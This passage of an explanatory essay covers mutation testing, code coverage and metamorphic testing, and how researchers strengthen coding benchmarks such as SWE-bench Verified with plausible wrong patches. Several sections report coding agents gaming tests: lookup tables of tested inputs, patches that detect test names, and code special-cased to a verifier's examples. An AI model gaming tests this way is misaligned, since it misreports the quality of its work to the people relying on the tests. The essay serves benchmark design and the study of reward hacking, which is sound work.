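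*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) describes the evidence on the hypothesis for ordinary programs as inconclusive. Program D fits the hypothesis, but no small change to A produces B or C. Whether tests chosen to kill A's mutants will also catch B and C depends on the coupling effect.

Mathur (2007) notes in the textbook *Foundations of Software Testing* that the coupling effect is an observation about programs, not a law. A plausible reason for it is that a large fault amounts to several small ones, and a test that detects one of them will usually detect the large fault, unless the other small faults hide its effect.

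Budd and colleagues give an example from an IBM statistics library. A routine that sorts data into intervals contained an error, planted for an earlier experiment, that made it read the upper limit of the data instead of the number of intervals. One mutant changes a different line so that it compares each data value with 1 instead of the upper limit. To kill that mutant, a tester needs a data value below 1 but above the upper limit, so the upper limit must be below 1. On such an input, the planted error gives zero or fewer intervals. The routine then tries to use an array position that doesn't exist, so the tester finds the planted error while trying to kill an unrelated mutant.

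They also used decision tables to find where coupling fails. A decision table is a program that chooses actions by matching a list of yes-or-no conditions against rules. They proved that if every rule leads to a different set of actions, tests that kill all of a table's simple mutants also distinguish it from every non-equivalent table with the same conditions and actions. Coupling can fail when rules are allowed to share a set of actions. They found two tables with four conditions that choose the same actions for eight test inputs but different actions for another input, even though those eight inputs kill every simple mutant of the first table.

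A held-out test for 2000 catches B as well as D, but the coupling effect fails completely if the agent can see the tests and store their answers in a table. The original argument for coupling was about faults that programmers make without regard to the tests, whereas an agent builds the table from the tests themselves.

A visible test for 2000 can still help an agent that would otherwise write D, since it shows that the century rule has an exception. The agent might then add the rule about multiples of 400, or it might add only `or y==2000`. The second program passes all four tests but is wrong about 2400.

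## Whether a high mutation score means that real faults are caught

With the test for 2000, the leap-year suite kills all six mutants, but a benchmark maker needs it to reject the wrong programs that people and agents write. Researchers have mostly used real faults from the histories of open-source projects to study whether suites that kill more mutants also catch more real faults.

### Code coverage

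The usual alternative to the mutation score is code coverage, the share of a program that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts statements, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions such as if-statements. Coverage can be measured in one run of the suite, but it shows only that code ran, not that any test checked the result. Program A is a single statement, so one test for 2023 gives it full statement coverage.

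A stricter measure, modified condition coverage, requires tests to cover every combination of true and false among the conditions in a decision. Program A has three conditions, so it has eight combinations, but only four can occur. One of those four occurs only for multiples of 400, so a tester using this measure would have found the missing test.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five large Java systems. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests, 1,000 of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), and compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than simple ones. They recommend using coverage to find code that the tests neglect, but advise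 against making it a target. Because they measured effectiveness with mutants, their results show that coverage predicts the mutation score poorly, but not which of the two better predicts whether a suite catches real faults.

### Whether mutants resemble real faults

For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues searched the histories of five Java programs for bug fixes. From 1,179 candidates, they kept the 357 faults they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. For each fault, they prepared two versions of the program that differ only by the fix, and pairs of test suites that differ only by one test that exposes the fault. They also made 230,000 mutants so that they could check whether the coupling effect holds for real faults.

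For 73% of the faults, the tool had made coupled mutants, which could have led a tester to a test that catches the fault. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants. These figures don't mean that a suite with a high mutation score catches 73% of faults.

In 258 of the 480 pairs of suites, adding the test that exposed the fault did not increase coverage, because other tests already ran the same code. Just and colleagues also found that the mutation score correlated with the detection of real faults more strongly than statement coverage did.

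### Comparing suites of equal size

Suite size could also explain that correlation, since a suite with more tests tends to kill more mutants and catch more faults. Just and colleagues also generated suites with the tool EvoSuite. When they set it to kill mutants, 24.1% of its suites detected a real fault, compared with 21.1% when they set it to cover branches. But the suites built to kill mutants had 171 tests on average, and the others had 21.

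The numbers in this table are invented to show how test suite size can mislead. They describe 200 suites for a program with one real fault, and "high" means a mutation score above 70%.

| Suites (invented numbers) | High-scoring suites that catch the fault | Low-scoring suites that catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small suites | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| 100 large suites | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
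| All 200 | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

Among suites of the same size, the score makes no difference. High-scoring suites look almost twice as good as low-scoring ones in the bottom row only because most of the high-scoring suites are large.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for test suite size. They used 231 of the 357 Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 suites of random sizes from a large pool of tests, and another 10,000 at each of several fixed sizes. When sizes varied, the correlation between mutation score and catching the fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among suites of equal size, it fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

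They then compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with all suites of the same size. For 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, the top suites were significantly more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. For the other 93 Java faults and 9 C faults, the top suites were not significantly better.

These two results are compatible if a higher score helps mainly near the top of the range. In 2017, Chekam and colleagues studied 61 real faults in C programs. According to a summary by Papadakis and colleagues, the study took suite size into account and found a strong link between score and fault detection only at high scores. Raising a score from, say, 40% to 60% may therefore achieve little, while killing the last few surviving mutants can be well worth the effort.

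The correlation is weak partly because few mutants behave like real faults. For half of the faults, Papadakis and colleagues found at least one mutant that behaved almost exactly like the fault under the tests, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like it. If 10 of 1,000 mutants resemble a fault, a suite can miss all 10 and still score 99%.

For a benchmark maker, the fair comparison is between suites of equal size, because the same effort could always go into writing more held-out tests. The top suites caught more faults than ordinary suites with the same number of tests, so surviving mutants seem to help in deciding which tests to write, but the score by itself is much less informative.

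Google's developers use surviving mutants in this way. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) states that writing a test for a mutant is worthwhile only if suites that detect the mutant would also detect real faults. Papadakis and colleagues also summarise a 2017 study of a safety-critical industrial system. The study concluded that mutation testing had improved the system's tests, but it included only two real faults.

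*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied the harnesses of ten popular open-source agent systems. A harness is the ordinary code around a language model that runs its tools and manages its memory. In the harness code that handles the model's output, the developers' tests killed 33.6% of mutants on average, from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code.

Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that uses a language model to write more tests. Its tests raised the mutation score by about 70% more than those of the strongest competing tool. They also detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the competing tool's tests detected 2. The mutation score therefore ranked the tools correctly but greatly understated the difference between them. The new tests also covered much more code, so they may have found the extra bugs just by running the code that contained them.

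### When a language model writes the tests

Papadakis and colleagues built their suites by drawing tests at random from a pool, whereas a language model writes a suite for a particular piece of code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the earlier work with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had once contained a real fault. The models saw the corrected version, and a suite counted as catching the fault if at least one of its tests passed on that version and failed on the faulty one.

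Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found that models whose test suites had higher average mutation scores also caught more real faults, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was still 0.83 when they kept exactly ten tests from each suite, so suite size does not explain it. They had only 13 data points, and two models count twice because they were run both with and without reasoning. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was weak. The mutation score therefore seems useful for choosing a model to write tests, but not for judging a particular suite from that model.

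Coverage can be even less informative. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports that most suites had line coverage close to 100% but their mutation scores varied widely, with a correlation of 0.11 between the two measures. Suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores, perhaps because the models wrote more tests for code that was harder to test.

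In a second experiment, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen gave the models the faulty version of each method. The models sometimes wrote tests that treated the fault as intended behaviour. One method should return yes when two pieces of text contain the same characters, but the faulty version returns no if Java stores them as different types. Given the corrected code, one model wrote a test that expects yes for such a pair, but given the faulty code it wrote one that expects no.

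Mutation testing can't reveal this problem because it starts from tests that pass on the given program, which excludes any test that exposes a fault already there. The same tests are missing when an agent writes a function and then derives tests from its own code.

### Harder mutants

An agent that sees only a specification can't copy a fault from the code. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gives agents a detailed description of a command-line program and requires them to write a complete test suite for it. It has 165 open-source programs with an average of 74 mutants each. A coding agent made the mutants, each of which breaks one requirement and as little else as possible, so 73% of them fail exactly one test in the reference suite.

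A test is valid if the correct program passes it, and only valid tests count towards the mutation score. Without this rule, a test that always fails would kill every mutant. The last column of the table comes from a separate task in which the same agents wrote the programs themselves.

| Agent's model | Valid tests | Mutation score | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
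| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

For four of the six agents, 88% to 96% of the tests were valid, but even the best agent killed only 55.5% of the mutants. When Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear specifications don't explain the low mutation scores.

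Sol's suites were about a fifth of the size of the reference suites, and the agents' tests often left out combinations of inputs. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep lets the user name several files, and one mutant ignores the second file. Opus tested the command with two files and killed the mutant, but Sol tried only one file. Combining the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini raised the share of killed mutants only to 59%.

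These scores aren't comparable with the 80% that developers' tests reached on Apache Commons. Egashira and colleagues selected mutants that few tests can kill, and built each one around a test in the reference suite, so that suite kills them all. They also acknowledge that their mutants may not resemble real faults.

They had to tell the mutating agent to change the program's logic, because otherwise it sometimes made unrealistic mutants by copying values from the test that was supposed to kill them. One such mutant of Skeema, a database tool, went wrong only when the configuration contained the two port numbers from the test. It is the reverse of program B, because it is wrong only on the tested input. A good test of the same requirement with different port numbers would not have killed it.

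In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also used an agent to make mutants, starting from the correct fixes for 500 real problems reported on GitHub. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, read each fix and its tests and then planted a kind of fault that programmers and models often produce. One kind of mutant removes the time limit from a network request, which makes no difference until a server fails to answer. Seven models then wrote test suites, which on average detected 71.04% of the mutants from a conventional rule-based tool but only 39.81% of the agent's.

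Part of that drop comes from the selection of mutants. Sun and colleagues ran the agent's candidates against ten model-written suites and kept those that most often went undetected. They also tested unselected mutants that a language model wrote from a few examples. The seven models detected an average of 55% of those, so about half of the drop appears even without selection.

Six of the seven models detected between 72% and 75% of the conventional mutants, but the same six detected between 33% and 64% of the agent's mutants. A suite's score on simple mutants can therefore be a poor guide to its score on subtler ones.

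The agent's mutants may also be more realistic. In a sample of 100 mutants, the tests that had exposed the original bug caught 70% of the agent's mutants and 39% of the rule-based ones. This comparison favours the agent, though, because Sun and colleagues accepted its mutants only if they failed at least one of those tests.

### Claude's tests compared with people's

Neither benchmark shows whether human developers would have done better. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) compares individual tests from three projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one of the projects, a reverse-engineering tool called Extractor, over several weeks, usually adding tests without being asked. People wrote most of the tests in the other two, Django and Pandas, which are large, long-established projects.

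| What the tests did | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | Pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed when Leith undid the code change they came with | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Killed mutants of the changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Killed mutants of the code they ran | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

The results are close on every measure. The figures in the first row make the tests look somewhat better than they are, because undoing a change that introduced a function removes the function, so even a useless test of it fails. Extractor is also a single project, which Leith developed with Claude.

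Leith found that older models wrote worse tests. In Quay, a system for storing software packages, 10.3% of the sampled tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% of those by later models. All seven models in SWE-Mutation date from 2025, so its detection rates probably understate what current models can do.

Leith's findings are compatible with the low scores in TestSuiteBench because Leith measured how well each test checks the code it runs, while TestSuiteBench measures whether a whole suite covers the specification. A suite of good tests can still leave many requirements untested. Matching human developers is also a modest standard, since their tests missed about half of the mutants too.

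### Reading a low score and a high score

A low mutation score is strong evidence that a test suite is weak, because every surviving mutant that isn't equivalent to the original program is a wrong program that the suite accepts. Some of these mutants may contain faults too unlikely to matter, but anyone can inspect them and decide.

Low scores can also point to faulty tests. Leith had AI agents examine the 42 Extractor tests that scored lowest on either of the two mutation measures. The agents found real defects in five of these tests and none in the 25 highest-scoring tests.

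However, a middling score can easily hide a defect. One of Extractor's tests is for code that treats lower-case and upper-case words separately, but the test checks only the upper-case part. It still killed 57% of the mutants of the changed lines and 55% of the mutants of the code it ran. Of the 37 mutants, 35 changed the surrounding code and only one changed the lower-case part. That mutant's survival showed the defect far more clearly than either score.

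A high score is weaker evidence of a strong suite, because it measures only whether the tests catch faults like the mutants. Suppose an agent writes program A correctly but adds a cache that, by mistake, returns the first answer on every later call. If each test starts the program afresh, this version passes the tests for 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, which together kill all six mutants of A. It is wrong whenever a later year in the same run needs a different answer from the first. Program A stores nothing between calls, so changing its operators or constants never produces a mutant with this fault. A tester would have to think of calling the function twice in one run, without a surviving mutant as a clue.

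## Strengthening coding benchmarks with plausible wrong solutions

A language model can write wrong versions of a program that no list of small edits would produce, such as program A with the faulty cache. A benchmark maker can ask the model for wrong versions that pass every existing test and then add tests that reject them. Several research groups have done this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects.

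According to Epoch AI, the agent in each task gets the code as it was before the developers fixed a problem, along with a written report of the problem, called the issue. The agent submits a set of changes to the code, called a patch. The benchmark applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the developers' fix (the reference solution), along with older tests that should still pass.

OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks before it published the benchmark. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), this screening checked only whether the tests wrongly reject valid patches, so it did not show how often they accept incorrect ones.

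### From small edits to wrong patches

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, made both kinds of mutant for all 500 tasks. Their tool, PROBE, applied 32 rule-based operators to the code that each reference solution had changed. It also gave GPT-5-mini the issue, the reference solution and the tests, and prompted it to write ten slightly wrong versions that would probably still pass.

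| Source of the mutants | Tasks with at least one survivor | Surviving mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 32 rule-based operators | 50 (10%) | 209 |
| GPT-5-mini | 380 (76%) | 1,915 |

The comparison favours the model, which could read the tests and was told to get past them, while PROBE chose the places for the rule-based edits at random. But the model found far more survivors, which are what a benchmark maker needs. The most common edit among the 209 surviving rule-based mutants, found in 55 of them, replaces a condition with `False`, the same edit that turns program A into program D.

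Li and colleagues examined 77 tasks with survivors. In 43 of them, the tests tried too few inputs. In 15, the tests never ran part of the changed code, and in 13 they checked the result too loosely. One fix in Django, a toolkit for building websites, was supposed to make a loop return page objects. The test turned the result into a plain list and compared the contents, so it also accepted patches that returned raw data.

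### How SWE-ABS works

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a longer process, using GPT-5. GPT-5 first reads the issue, the reference solution and the developers' tests, and writes more tests for unusual cases. It then looks for tests that depend on how the reference solution happens to work, and loosens them. In a task about a misleading error message in Astropy, an astronomy library, one new test required the message to match word for word. The loosened version checks only that the message includes a few key words and the names of the expected and actual columns.

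Next, SWE-ABS finds the lines in the same function or class that supply values to the lines changed by the fix or depend on them. It then checks which of these lines no test executes, and GPT-5 writes tests for those.

The second stage uses mutants to find wrong results that the tests don't detect. GPT-5 writes up to two wrong patches per task. Each patch must pass the developers' tests, and GPT-5 must explain why it is wrong. In another Astropy task, a file reader had to recognise the missing-data marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The wrong patch accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passes because the developers' tests used only the first two spellings.

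Sometimes the model fails to write a wrong patch. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, it described a fault in the handling of grid lines, but its code differed from the reference solution only by a missing comment. To identify such equivalent mutants, SWE-ABS uses three language models to judge whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference solution, then takes the majority verdict. On a sample of 100 mutants, this verdict matched human judgements about equivalence 98% of the time.

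If the models vote that a mutant is wrong but it passes all the tests, GPT-5 writes a test that the reference solution passes and the mutant fails. If they vote that a mutant is equivalent but it fails a test, that test is too strict, so GPT-5 loosens it. The whole process costs about $2.50 per task.

### The Django password

One task asks for a change to how Django starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. Django has to pass the database password through an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. Python requires the value to be text, so the reference solution converts the password first:

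`subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`

Many agents wrote the line without the conversion:

`env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`

Both versions work when the password is "secret", as in the original test. The second version fails if someone configures the password as the number 123456, without quotation marks. SWE-ABS added a test with a numeric password, which rejected 25 patches that had passed before.

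The fault is real, but the shorter line doesn't look like gaming. The issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. They took patches from 30 agents, so most of the agents missed this requirement, which suggests that it was hard to infer from the issue.

PROBE found a different gap in the same task. The original test assumes that no password is already set in the environment, and one of PROBE's mutants fails when one is. Adding the numeric password to the tests therefore doesn't make them complete.

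### What happened to the scores

Yu, Cao and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.78%). They rejected at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), and Yu, Cao and colleagues call these tasks strengthened. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, and its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. All 30 agents changed rank, though their original scores spanned only 8.4 points.

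The mutants caused a fairly small part of this drop. Simply asking a model for more tests lowered scores by 10.34 points on average, about 70% of the total effect. Adding tests for uncovered code brought the drop to 11.30 points, and adding tests based on mutants brought it to 14.56. The tests based on mutants exposed wrong patches in 53 more tasks, but Yu, Cao and colleagues didn't check whether the same number of further ordinary tests would have exposed them too.

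The study dates from March 2026 and uses patches submitted by the end of 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents. SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its standing. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after an audit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the audit examined 138 hard tasks and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions. Epoch AI continued to evaluate models on 484 of the 500 tasks, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

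OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and, by Rajan's account, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. SWE-ABS had already lowered scores on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks by 16.46 points on average, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

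### Different methods, different scores

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) had earlier strengthened the benchmark without mutants. A language model wrote new tests from the issue and the code, and the researchers ran them on the reference solution and on patches that agents had submitted. When the results differed, two people decided whether the original tests were too weak. The researchers found 26 tasks with weak tests and 92 wrong patches that had passed the original tests. This method works only for tasks that some agent has already passed, whereas PROBE and SWE-ABS can make mutants for any task with a reference solution.

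As with GenProg's flawed scripts, better tests can't help if the benchmark parses their results incorrectly. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found errors in the code that parses the test logs. When a test's name and result were on different lines, the code could mistake a comment for the name. Correcting such errors exposed 79 wrong patches, some of which the new tests had also caught.

The table shows how five leading agents score with each set of tests. The figures for UTBoost come from Li and colleagues, who reran it with the same model as PROBE.

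| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

SWE-ABS has the largest effect partly because it keeps every kind of extra test, while PROBE keeps a test only if it rejects a surviving mutant. PROBE's 1,014 new tests across 211 tasks lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Three runs of PROBE gave similar average drops, from 6.24 to 7.06 points.

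Across those ten agents, PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost rejected 129, but both rejected only 14 of the same patches. The agents together had about 3,850 passing patches, so two methods that rejected the same numbers at random would share about 11 (329 × 129 / 3,850). If both methods were finding most of the wrong patches, the overlap would be much larger, so either many wrong patches still pass or some of the rejected ones are correct.

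### How easily a wrong patch passes

Rajan's audit measured how often a model can get a deliberately wrong patch past the existing tests. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution for each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model produced passing patches for 14 of them (28.6%), the figure reported in the first version of the paper. For three of those tasks, every passing patch was the reference solution again. Rajan then ran the remaining patches and the reference solutions on the same inputs, and found that for 11 tasks (22.4%) the tests had accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference.

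Some of these patches are blatant. One checks which functions are running and behaves differently if they include either of two specific tests. Another sets up a secure database connection only for the file names used in the test.

With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on which differences count. If the patch must fail on an input that the issue describes, the rates are 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. All 49 tasks come from two of the 12 projects.

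Newer benchmarks have the same weakness to varying degrees. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports repairing or removing 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and Sonnet 5.5 got a wrong patch past the tests in 23 of them. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but is a table of the 16 tested queries, so it works like program B.

On DeepSWE, another 2026 benchmark, the same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Much simpler mutants, made by removing one piece of the reference solution, revealed more gaps without requiring a clever attacker. *Veritas* (2026) reports that such a mutant received full marks on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, though some of the removed pieces may not have been necessary.

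### Correct patches that the new tests reject

All these methods judge new tests by the reference solution, but a correct patch can work differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code.

In one SWE-ABS task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed binary data. The reference solution fixed the crash and also happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test then required the text to be at most 42 characters, although the issue sets no limit.

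Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found overly specific tests in 53, and corrected them before calculating their main results. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is the share of tasks with overly specific tests. It doesn't show what share of correct patches the tests would reject.

Without those 53 tasks, SWE-ABS strengthens 206 tasks and rejects 1,683 patches (15.2%), and scores fall by 11.22 points on average. The other 501 rejections depend on tests in tasks where people had to correct the model's work. The lower figures are safer, though they also leave out some patches that are certainly wrong.

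PROBE automatically checks for false rejection. It rewrites the reference solution without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discards any test that the rewritten version fails. A language model then screens the remaining tests. Together, these checks removed 23% of the candidate tests. But the first check can't catch a test that requires behaviour specific to the reference solution. In the pytest example, the rewritten solution would still shorten the text to 42 characters, so only the language model's screening could catch the bad test.

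Li and colleagues also examined 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged all of them wrong, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere in the paper. This is the best direct evidence that such a method rarely rejects correct work, but they were judging the results of a tool they had built.

Without such checks, tests written by language models are unreliable. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the reference solution. A model judge rated 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which Rajan cites, found that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones.

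A stricter check is to deliberately write a correct solution that differs from the reference. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of similar problems. Whenever Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol flagged a test as possibly too strict, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference solution in the flagged detail. The audit counted an error only if the tests rejected such a patch, and it found errors in 1,091 tasks (48%). These were the original tests, so false rejection was common even before any strengthening. Running the same check on the tests that SWE-ABS and PROBE added would be more convincing than rewriting the reference solution.

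Project maintainers can also judge patches without relying on the tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. But the maintainers could also object to code quality, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. The review supports the view that passing patches are often not good enough, but it doesn't show how many behave wrongly.

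### Gaming or ordinary error

Agents on SWE-bench Verified don't receive the tests that came with the fix, so they can't copy the expected values into their code. A model may remember a public task from its training data, but it would then be more likely to reproduce the developers' fix than to write a wrong patch.

The rejected patches mostly look like mistakes. Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 of them by cause. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 fixed only part of the problem. In one Django task, a button should appear for anyone with permission to add an item. The agent also required permission to change items, so the button disappeared for users who could add items but not change them. Yu, Cao and colleagues suggest that training models to pass tests encourages such shallow work, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

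The recorded runs behind SWE-agent-LM, an open coding model, contain clearer cases of gaming. Its developers had kept only runs whose patches passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these patches whose code differed from the reference solution. On inputs that the issue describes, 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference, but a reviewing model classified only 60 (6.9%) as wrong. Most of the others differed harmlessly, such as in formatting or the order of results.

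At least two of the 60 use special-casing. One skips the exact data path that the test checks. The other detects the test's random numbers and returns answers from a stored table. Others could easily be honest mistakes, such as a patch to a syntax-highlighting library that loads only 400 of its 589 language definitions. Rajan didn't count special-casing and honest mistakes separately, and all the reviewers were models.

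Wrong patches were even rarer among leading models on DeepSWE. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five of these models. Of those patches, 542 behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement in the instructions, but only 12 (0.9%) met Rajan's strict standard for being wrong. TestJack, another auditing method, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two audits used different models, runs and standards of proof, so the true rate could be well above 0.9%. Even a reliable rate of wrong patches would include honest mistakes, so it could only set an upper limit on this kind of gaming.

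## Metamorphic relations: checking answers against each other

SWE-ABS and PROBE both used a reference solution to decide whether a new test was right, and some of their tests rejected correct patches that worked differently. Metamorphic testing needs no reference solution, because it checks a program's outputs on related inputs against each other.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method as a way to derive further tests from those a program has already passed. One of their examples is a faulty binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it could be. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in sixth place, so 18 must be in fifth place and 40 in seventh. But the program can't find either of them, because it skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half.

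Anyone can check that answer by looking at the list. The shortest route through a large road network is much harder to check, because that means ruling out every other route. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from a to c must be as long as the shortest route from c to a. And if the shortest route from c to a passes through b, the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to its length. Chen and colleagues used these two rules to expose a bug that made a program overwrite distances it had already found instead of keeping the shorter ones.

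Later papers call the original input the source input and the new input built from it the follow-up input. A metamorphic relation is a rule linking the inputs and outputs that every correct program obeys. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, write it, for a function f and at least two inputs, as

R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

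where the first few inputs are source inputs and the rest are follow-up inputs. A follow-up input can depend on the source's output as well as on the source itself. In the binary search, the program's answer of sixth place tells the tester to search next for whatever is in fifth place.

Rules of this kind were in use before they were called metamorphic relations. One example is that sin x must equal sin(180° − x). Segura, Sánchez and colleagues trace the use of such identities to earlier work on numerical programs.

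### The 400-year rule

The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so a leap-year function must give the same answer for y and y+400. The table shows the answers of the four leap-year programs, and of a function that always returns no, for three pairs of years.

| Program | 2024 and 2424 | 1624 and 2024 | 2000 and 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| B (table of three years) | yes, crash | crash, yes | crash, crash |
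| C (`y==2024`) | yes, **no** | no, **yes** | no, no |
| D (no rule for multiples of 400) | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |
| Always no | no, no | no, no | no, no |

C breaks the relation only when the source is 2024 or 1624, because only those two pairs include 2024. For any other source, it answers "no" for both years and passes. A tester who drew 100 sources at random from the years 1 to 9,600 would have about a 2% chance of catching C. But 2024 is already in the visible test suite, and using it as a source catches C. Tested inputs make the best sources for detecting test-gaming, because those are the inputs a gamed program treats differently. The tests for 2023 and 1900 don't help, since C's stored answer for them is "no", the same answer it gives for every year except 2024.

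D passes for every source because its rule, though wrong, repeats every 400 years as the right one does. The function that always returns "no" also passes. Satisfying the relation is therefore necessary for a program to be correct, but not sufficient.

The relation divides the years 1 to 10,000 into 400 groups of 25, and the answer for one year in a group fixes the answers for the rest, so 2^400 behaviours satisfy it. Of the 2^9,997 behaviours that pass the three tests, only 2^397 also satisfy the relation, but D is among them.

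Catching D takes a relation that uses the rule D lacks. One such relation is that exactly one of any four consecutive century years is a leap year. With 1900 as the source, the follow-up inputs are 2000, 2100 and 2200. D answers no for all four and fails, as do C and the function that always returns no. However, a tester who had forgotten the exception for multiples of 400 wouldn't think of this relation, just as they wouldn't think of a test for 2000. The program `y%400==0` also satisfies both relations, although it misses 96 of every 97 leap years. The ordinary test for 2024 rejects that program, so relations work best alongside some tests with known answers.

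### Isomorphic Perturbation Testing

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a metamorphic relation to look for test-gaming in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An automatic checker, called a verifier, then applies the rule to the puzzle's trains and compares the results with the labels.

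A model can satisfy this verifier by listing the eastbound trains by name (train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound, and so on), without finding any pattern. This special-casing works like program B.

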